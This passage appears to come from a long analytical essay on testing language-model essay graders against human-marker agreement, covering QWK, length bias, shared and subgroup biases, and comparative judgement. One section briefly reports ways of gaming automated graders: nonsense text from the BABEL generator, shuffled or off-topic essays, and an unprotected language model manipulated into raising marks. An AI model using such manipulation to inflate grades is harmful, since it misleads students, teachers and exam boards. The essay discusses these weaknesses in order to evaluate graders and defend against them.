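This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an "error" here is the distance from one person's mark. Suppose a marker gives 58 to an essay whose true score is 65. Three excellent graders would all give it about 65, and all three would count as about seven marks too generous. Controlling for the human mark does not fix this, because essays with the same human mark still have different true scores. The models may well share biases, and the bunching suggests that they share at least one, but these statistics would also be high if the models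 were all accurate. A second human mark would help to distinguish shared bias from shared accuracy, because if the models were right about an essay that the first marker underrated, a second marker would also tend to give it a higher mark.

A similar problem affects the finding that machine marks depend more than human marks do on features of the language, such as range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. These features, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the ensemble's marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Random error makes human marks harder to predict from anything. If their reliability were 0.47, the 11.1% would correspond to about 24% of the variation in true scores, which would close about half the gap.

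### How often would two markers agree on a degree class?

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* presents the project's results to universities. According to its summary, AI and human markers gave the same degree band on 35% to 65% of submissions, and no system is yet "good enough". The bands are First (70 and above), upper second (60 to 69), lower second (50 to 59), Third (40 to 49) and fail. Staff and students told the researchers that agreement on the band means more to them than a correlation does.

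Two human markers might not do much better than 35% to 65% agreement. OPRAISE mentions that two markers' marks often correlate only moderately, but it gives no human figure to compare with its band results. We can estimate one by assuming that two markers are equally severe, that their marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 points, and that every band is 10 points wide. If their marks correlate at 0.70, the gap between the two marks has a standard deviation of 9 × √(2 × 0.30), or about 7 points, and the markers will choose the same band only about 49% of the time. The figure is about 39% if the correlation is 0.47, and about 73% if it is 0.93.

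In reality the top band runs from 70 to 100, so markers will agree more often in a class with many Firsts. The three universities' marks also differ in average and spread. The next table repeats the calculation with the real bands and each university's average and standard deviation.

| University | Two markers correlating at 0.47 | At 0.70 | At 0.93 | AI ensemble with official mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
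| Cambridge | 48% | 58% | 78% | 63% |
| Nottingham | 49% | 59% | 80% | 53% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 38% | 47% | 71% | 35% |

The ensemble's 63% at Cambridge, plus or minus about nine points for chance, is at least respectable. Two human markers would probably have to correlate at more than 0.70 to beat it. At Manchester Metropolitan, the ensemble is slightly below the lowest estimate for human markers. The Nottingham result is in between and looks a little better here than it did on correlation, probably partly because most Nottingham marks are near the middle.

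According to OPRAISE, band agreement at all three universities fell short of what people would "typically" consider appropriate for adopting AI marking. If that threshold is 85%, two human markers whose marks correlated at 0.93 would also miss it at all three. Missing it could be a good argument for double marking, or for basing degrees on many assignments, as universities do, but it doesn't distinguish the AI from a human marker. The estimates for human markers assume that marks follow a bell curve and that both markers are equally severe. Real pairs often differ in severity, which would lower the human figures further.

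### Studies with a human figure of their own

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 report how closely human markers agreed with each other on the same essays. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested six models from the GPT and Llama families on two of the ASAP questions. They compared each model with each marker separately, so models and people were both measured against a single marker's scores. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two experienced examiners and seven AI models mark 120 short pieces by 30 students of Chinese.

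| Work | Statistic | Two people | AI | What the AI figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP question 1 (Mathew and colleagues) | QWK | 0.72 | 0.28 to 0.30 | Best model with each person |
| ASAP question 1 | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.57 | Best model with each person |
| ASAP question 7 | QWK | 0.72 | 0.19 to 0.20 | Best model with each person |
| ASAP question 7 | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.52 | Best model with each person |
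| Chinese stories (Song and colleagues) | Average correlation | 0.75 | 0.54 | One model with another |
| Chinese emails | Average correlation | 0.85 | 0.65 | One model with another |

Comparison with the human figure shows that the models in Mathew and colleagues' study did clearly worse than human markers, but QWK exaggerates the gap. On question 1, the correlation between the best model, Llama 3, and the true scores works out at about 0.66, against 0.85 for one marker. Llama 3's QWK is much lower than its correlation because its marks had a different average and spread. They were typically 1.25 marks from a person's on a six-point scale, whereas the two people were typically 0.35 marks apart. A school could remove some of this difference by adding a fixed amount to every Llama 3 mark.

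Song and colleagues' AI figures show how closely seven different models agreed with one another, rather than with human markers. One of the seven, ChatGPT-3.5, was already old. A school would normally use one model, so it needs to know how well that model agrees with people. Agreement among models is a poor substitute for that information. Corsi and colleagues' three models agreed with one another at a QWK above 0.74, but their agreement was closest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human marks.

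Song and colleagues also estimated how reliable marks would be if a testing body combined people and models. One person and two models gave more reliable marks than three models. For the emails, though, adding a second model to one person and one model made the marks slightly less reliable, because AI then made up two-thirds of the average.

A measured human baseline can also show that a set of essays is unsuitable for testing graders. For *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five people independently marked scripts that each contained five physics essays. On average, the rank correlation between two markers was 0.05, and their scores differed by almost seven marks. If we treat 0.05 as the reliability of one person's marks, even a perfect grader would correlate at only about 0.23 with one marker, and at about 0.47 with the average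 of all five, which the study used as its reference. A grader that gave random marks would correlate with people at around zero, nearly matching the human baseline. A low correlation between machine and human marks on these essays would therefore tell us little about the grader, but without the human baseline, readers might have blamed the AI.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) examines whether a model could replace a human rater on tasks in medicine and economics that test how students reason about online sources. The human raters reached at least "tentatively acceptable" agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine, but on only 5 of 31 in economics. On the other criteria, human agreement fell below that level, so matching it would be a very modest achievement for a model.

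The researchers add that agreement would fall if a model were more accurate than the raters. This is true if the raters share a bias that the model lacks, but agreement would rise if the raters' errors are independent.

More data of this kind is becoming available. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) includes a public subset of its data.

### Finding the figure that a study left out

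Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on three public datasets. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, where it gave one overall mark. It reached 0.41 on DREsS and 0.32 on ELLIPSE, where it gave separate marks for six traits. They conclude that models are better at overall marks than at separate ones, and that on ELLIPSE the model judged cohesion much better than grammar. They don't report human–human agreement, and acknowledge that without it they can't easily separate the model's errors from legitimate disagreement.

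Uto provides the missing human-agreement figures for ELLIPSE. Two people from a pool of 26 trained raters marked each essay, and the QWK between them was 0.47 to 0.52, depending on the trait. Kucia and colleagues compared the model with the combined human mark, so the right benchmark is Uto's estimate of how well a third marker would agree with the average of two.

The table also includes an estimate of the model's QWK after correcting its average harshness. The estimate applies the approximate QWK formula given earlier to the averages and spreads that Kucia and colleagues published.

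| Trait | Model's average minus human average (five-point scale) | Model's QWK | Estimated QWK without the average difference | One more marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

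On cohesion, the model's QWK of 0.57 is about what another trained marker would get, though it would look mediocre without the human figures. On grammar, its QWK is only 0.20, but most of the shortfall comes from giving every essay about one point too few. With that corrected, the model would still be behind a human marker on five of the six traits, but by much less. The comparison is approximate because Uto used only the official test essays, while Kucia and colleagues used almost the whole dataset.

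Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting such offsets before trying methods that need more resources. For most combinations of model, trait and prompt on ELLIPSE, a sample of five essays was enough to detect an offset. A college would need more than five to estimate its size well, and should make its own estimate because the offset varies between studies. Corsi and colleagues' models gave lower marks than the human markers on average, while those in the study that Times Higher Education described mostly gave higher marks.

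The low human agreement on ELLIPSE also weakens the conclusion that models are better at overall marks. Some of the gap between 0.60 and 0.32 may exist because the ELLIPSE marks are less reliable than those in ASAP 2.0. Uto's ASAP figures cannot test this, because they describe the essays from the 2012 contest and ASAP 2.0 is a different collection.

DREsS (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2024) is harder to check because only one instructor marked each of its classroom essays, which come from English courses at a South Korean college. Yoo and colleagues later had five other experts re-mark 227 of the essays, and the new marks agreed with the old ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.193. They describe this as "slight agreement" and, in the next sentence, as "substantial" considering how subjective the task is.

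A kappa of 0.193 can't be compared directly with a QWK of 0.41, because plain kappa treats a 3.5 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, and this scale has nine possible marks. Under the bell-curve assumptions used for degree bands, and with the spread of marks that Kucia and colleagues report for DREsS, a kappa of 0.19 could correspond to a correlation of about 0.75 or 0.80. If the markers also differed in severity or made occasional wild errors, the correlation could be very different. Calculating QWK from the existing 227 pairs of marks would allow a direct comparison.

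Mathew and colleagues also used the DREsS classroom essays, and their best model had a QWK of 0.34. They state that models agreed with people much less closely than people agreed with each other "across all datasets". Their figures show this for the two ASAP questions, but for DREsS they had only one marker per essay, so there was no human agreement to compare with.

### Checking a new claim

A reader who meets a new figure for a language-model grader can ask these questions, roughly in this order.

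1. Did at least two people mark the same essays independently, and does the report give their agreement in the same statistic? If not, look for a separate study of the same dataset before borrowing a figure from different essays.
2. What was the AI compared with? If it was an average of several marks, the human figure has to allow for that.
3. Is the human agreement high enough for the test to mean anything? If two markers correlate at 0.05, matching them is no achievement.
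4. Do the averages and spreads of the marks explain a low QWK? A constant difference in severity is easy to correct, and a poor ordering of the essays is not.
5. Is the figure the best of many models and prompts? It should come from essays that the researchers did not use to choose between them.
6. How many essays have two human marks? With 50 or 100, a small difference between the AI and a second marker could easily be chance.
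7. Were the essays, the markers and the version of the model like the ones you would use? Corsi and colleagues' results suggest that even another psychology department may be too different.

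## What matching the human baseline does not prove

An automated grader can agree with human markers as closely as they agree with each other and still be unfit to mark essays. Agreement shows only that the two sets of marks are similar. The grader may base its marks on different qualities from those the markers reward, and the markers may be wrong.

### The same marks from a word count

A grader that considers only an essay's length can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. Attali and Burstein (2006) acknowledge this in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, a paper on the program that ETS has used since 1999, and add, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." Perelman quotes their admission in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*.

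Perelman blames the exams as well as the programs. He combined College Board reports, another researcher's study and data from his own tests at MIT to see how well essay length predicted marks under different time limits. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in marks on 25-minute essays (a correlation of 0.63 to 0.77), about 20% on one-hour essays (about 0.45), and 10% or less when students had 72 hours (at most 0.32). A word count could therefore predict marks about as well as a second human marker on a 25-minute essay but be nearly useless on coursework. The figures come from different tests and students, so extra time may not explain the whole drop.

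Word counts still do well against language models. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) used 100 of 1,000 American school students' essays from ASAP 2.0 to learn which lengths went with which marks. On the remaining essays, length alone reached a QWK of 0.69, compared with the dataset's human–human figure of 0.745. The best of 18 open-weight (downloadable) models reached 0.60 when marking without examples. The best proprietary model reached 0.75, but on only 50 essays.

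Combining length with the average mark of the three best open-weight models raised QWK to 0.76. A vendor could truthfully say this combination matches human markers. But in one of the formulas Rangel and Davalos fitted, doubling an essay's length adds almost a mark out of six, even if the models' marks stay the same. They advise against using length to make important decisions about students, and recommend publishing the word count's QWK beside the grader's so that readers can see how much the grader adds.

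A strong link between marks and length doesn't prove a fault, because longer essays often contain better-developed arguments. In the same study, the models' marks also reflected more than length, with a median rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.73 for human marks. Kucia and colleagues found a similar gap on ASAP 2.0 but the reverse on ELLIPSE, where the correlation with length was 0.33 for the model and 0.18 for people. Testers therefore need to check on their own essays whether a language model rewards length too much or too little.

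*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated data to demonstrate a simple check for length bias. The tester subtracts the average human mark from the machine mark for each piece of writing, then tests whether the difference grows with length. The difference grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length, a bias that the tutorial's earlier checks on reliability and agreement had not detected. Random errors in the human marks don't bias this check.

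### When students write for the machine

Agreement studies often use essays that students wrote for human readers. Williamson repeats a warning from the 2012 ETS framework that students are very likely to write differently if they know a program will mark their work. An agreement figure based on essays written for human readers may then no longer apply.

*Stumping E-Rater*, an ETS study by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002), examined how e-rater might go wrong if it marked high-stakes essays alone. One weakness was repetition. According to a 2014 summary of the study, later versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human markers. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that Perelman and three students then built to string together nonsense sentences full of long, rare words. E-rater gave its essays high marks, and ETS later developed a flag for those too.

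An ordinary agreement study would probably have missed both weaknesses, because few students in the sample would have repeated themselves at length or submitted nonsense. Flags also catch only the tricks someone has already thought of. Newer systems have weaknesses too. Williamson cites a 2023 comparison in which shuffled words, off-topic essays and complicated nonsense fooled graders built on BERT more easily than they fooled an older feature-based program. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that an unprotected language model could also be made to give an essay higher marks when the essay was no better.

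A less dramatic but more likely harm is to teaching. Perelman argues that if long sentences and obscure vocabulary earn high marks, teachers will teach students to write that way. Human markers who reward this style would have the same effect.

### Biases that markers share

Suppose each marker's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the quality of the essay, with a variance of 6; a preference for long words that all the markers share, with a variance of 2; and random error, with a variance of 2. Two markers' scores then correlate at 8/10, or 0.80. Grader A has learned the preference for long words from the markers, and grader B has not. Both make random errors as large as a marker's.

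| | Correlation with a marker | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Another marker | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Grader A, which shares the bias | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Grader B, which lacks the bias | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Grader B measures quality best of the graders in the table, but it would fail both the 0.70 floor and the 0.10 limit from 2012. It would still fail after correcting for random error, because the markers' true score includes their preference for long words.

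The same agreement figures could also mean the opposite. Suppose instead that the markers all recognise and reward sound argument, which grader B can't detect. That part of their marks now counts as quality, so a marker's correlation with quality is 0.89 and grader B's is only 0.75. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to work out what the markers are rewarding and decide whether it deserves marks.

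On 36 of the 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays, at least two-thirds of the models were two or more marks away from the human mark. They marked 24 of these lower than people did, and those 24 had a median length of 674 words, against 340 for the whole sample. The models may have missed good development, or people may have rewarded length. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models which give less weight to length may be closer to what the mark scheme describes. Their data can't settle which explanation is right, but a few experts could learn a lot by reading those 36 essays without seeing any marks. The same question applies to Corsi and colleagues' finding that machine marks depend more on linguistic features, which the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) calls rewarding "style over substance".

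Williamson lists four possible aims for an automated grader: to predict human marks, to complement them, to replicate them with their flaws, or to improve on them. Agreement alone supports only the first aim. A developer who claims to improve on human marking should expect some disagreement with human markers, and needs to show that the grader is usually right when it disagrees.

### Errors that fall on one group or keep recurring

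Perelman cites two ETS reports in which e-rater gave native Mandarin speakers higher marks than human markers did, in some cases by nearly 0.40 standard deviations. It gave some African American students, particularly men, lower marks than human markers did.

Errors like these barely change overall agreement. Suppose two markers correlate at 0.80, and a grader is exactly like another marker except that it marks one group, 10% of the students, 0.40 standard deviations too high. If that group is otherwise typical, the grader's correlation with a marker falls only to 0.79, and its average mark rises by 0.04 standard deviations. Only a separate check on the group, like the subgroup limit in the 2012 framework, would reveal the problem.

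A gap between human and machine marks for one group doesn't show which of them is biased. Students' later course grades can help show this. Perelman cites a study of a college placement test in which the program IntelliMetric marked the essays. The test predicted lower course grades for African American and Hispanic students than they went on to earn. This is evidence against the test, but to attribute the error to IntelliMetric, we would need to know whether human marks for the same essays predicted those grades any better.

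Some groups of students don't exist yet when the tester collects the essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which language-model graders favoured text written by GPT models over text written by people. A study based on essays written before ChatGPT could not detect that bias, which would now favour students who had a chatbot write their work.

An automated grader can also repeat the same error across a student's essays. Williamson quotes ETS guidance that disagreements between two people reflect their individual quirks, while disagreements between a person and a machine may also include systematic differences. Suppose a human marker and an automated grader are each typically 2 marks out on a single essay, so they look equally good. If ten different people each mark one of a student's ten essays, their errors partly cancel, and the typical error in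 the average is 0.63 marks. If the automated grader marks all ten, and half of its error variance comes from a constant error caused by the student's style, the typical error in the average is 1.48 marks.

One teacher who marked all ten essays could have the same problem, so the grader's disadvantage is greatest in public exams, where boards spread a student's work across many examiners. Combining several models may not help much. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the median mark of the three best models had a QWK of 0.59, slightly below the best model's 0.60. After recalibration on 100 human-marked essays, the average of the three had a QWK of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the best one, so the models shared some but not all of their errors.

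### Are machines held to a stricter standard?

These are demanding tests for a machine, and people might fail some of them too. Williamson describes a debate about whether holding machines to them is a double standard. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold AI to an "unrealistically high standard" of transparency, because human decisions are opaque too. That is a fair point about marking. ETS acknowledges that researchers know little about how markers think, and a marker who explains a mark may be making up a justification afterwards.

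Maclure replied in 2021 that this argument compares machines with isolated individuals, whereas people make important decisions within institutions that exist partly to limit individual failings. A judge may be biased, for example, but the judicial system has procedures meant to counteract that. Williamson sees a parallel with exam boards, which train examiners, standardise their marking and monitor it. Adams added in 2023 that we can often understand people's decisions through the social norms they follow, even when they can't explain themselves.

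Maclure is right that the comparison should be between whole marking systems. But an exam board could check an automated grader too, by testing it with seeds and having people re-mark a sample of the essays it grades. Human marking is also checked less than the comparison with courts suggests, since England's boards have most answers marked only once. The stronger reason for caution is that a faulty grader could affect all the scripts, while a bad examiner affects a fraction of them. That justifies stricter tests for a grader that marks alone, but not a requirement that it make no errors.

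Newton, also cited by Williamson, observes that the public tolerates random error in marking more than bias. In Newton's account, society uses qualifications to distribute opportunities because it has rejected bribery and nepotism, so bias undermines the purpose of qualifications. Random error favours no one, and Newton calls it "almost fair by definition". An automated grader with the same QWK as a human marker could therefore cause much more anger if its errors fell on one group. This is a claim about what people will accept, and random error can still deprive a student of a university place.

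### Evidence that does not rest on single marks

One way to test a grader without human marks is to change an essay in a way that should not affect its mark, then run the grader again. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a grader based on GPT-5 models by adding meaningless text, introducing spelling errors and submitting off-topic answers. One of these changes had moved an earlier system's marks by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale. Whether a change should affect the mark can depend on the exam. Spelling errors should not matter in a test of collaboration skills but may matter in a test of English, and an off-topic answer should lose marks in either.

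*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes small changes to the prompt, such as adding typos and line breaks and replacing words with synonyms. If these changes make the marks vary widely, the grader has a problem even if it agrees well with human markers.

The opposite test makes a change that should alter the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed answers to health questions so that an answer that had met a criterion would now fail it, or vice versa. The model changed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases. Ambiguous criteria or badly written reversals may explain some of the failures. The answers were not essays, but a similar test would suit an essay grader.

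Such tests are harder to design than they look because, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out, any edit to a text changes more than the feature the tester has in mind. Padding an essay makes it longer, for instance, but may also make it repetitive. Testers can try several edits aimed at the same feature, and should also give some of the altered essays to human markers. If the markers reward padding too, the grader is no worse than they are in that respect.

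Comparative judgement tests a grader against many people's choices instead of one person's mark. Judges see two essays at a time and pick the better one, and a statistical model uses their choices to place all the essays on one scale. In the usual model, the probability that essay A beats essay B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))), where *a* and *b* are their positions on the scale. An essay wins 73% of the time if it is one unit higher than the other, and 88% if it is two units higher. A judge's severity has no effect, because even a harsh judge must choose one of the two. Using several judges reduces random error, but not any bias they share.

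*The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reviews a year of results from AI judges at No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools. Both help run the company, which sells the service, so they have an interest in good results. On creative writing, two people choose the same essay about 85% of the time, and the AI agrees with people 82% to 83% of the time. If all pairs were equally difficult and the judges' errors were independent, a person would pick the better essay about 92% of the time and the AI about 89%. Comparing the human and AI percentages is fair only if they come from equally difficult pairs, because any two judges will agree when one essay is much better.

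The company also tested the AI in ways that didn't rely on agreement. When it split schools between AI and human judges, the correlations between children's results in one session and the next were very similar for the two groups. In Australian schools, the AI's results for Years 2 to 6 followed the expected curve, with writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly. These results are encouraging, but a word count might pass both tests, because older children usually write more and a child who writes a lot in one session will probably do so in the next. The evidence would be more convincing if the AI's results still predicted the next session's human judgements after accounting for length.

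Christodoulou reviews the biggest disagreements between the AI and human judges and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting, which suggests that the AI is often right when the two differ. She has also found no systematic way to game the AI judges, though the company plans to test them with essays designed to fool them. For now, AI makes 90% of the judgements and people make 10%, so that people see every piece of writing twice. Two human judgements per piece should be enough to reveal a fault affecting many essays, but are too few to show reliably that the AI was wrong about one child's writing.

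Later performance is a more independent test. A college could have both a person and the automated grader mark its entrance essays, then see which marks better predict students' course grades, provided that neither helped set those grades. In the earlier example of a shared liking for long words, suppose course grades correlate at 0.60 with essay quality and are unrelated to the liking. Grader B, which lacks the bias, failed the agreement test, but its marks would correlate with course grades at 0.52, compared with 0.46 for a human marker's.

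The college would need about 1,200 students for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small. The test would also fail if the lecturers who set the course grades liked long words too. Grades from work that involves little writing would avoid this problem, but they are weaker evidence of whether someone can write an essay.
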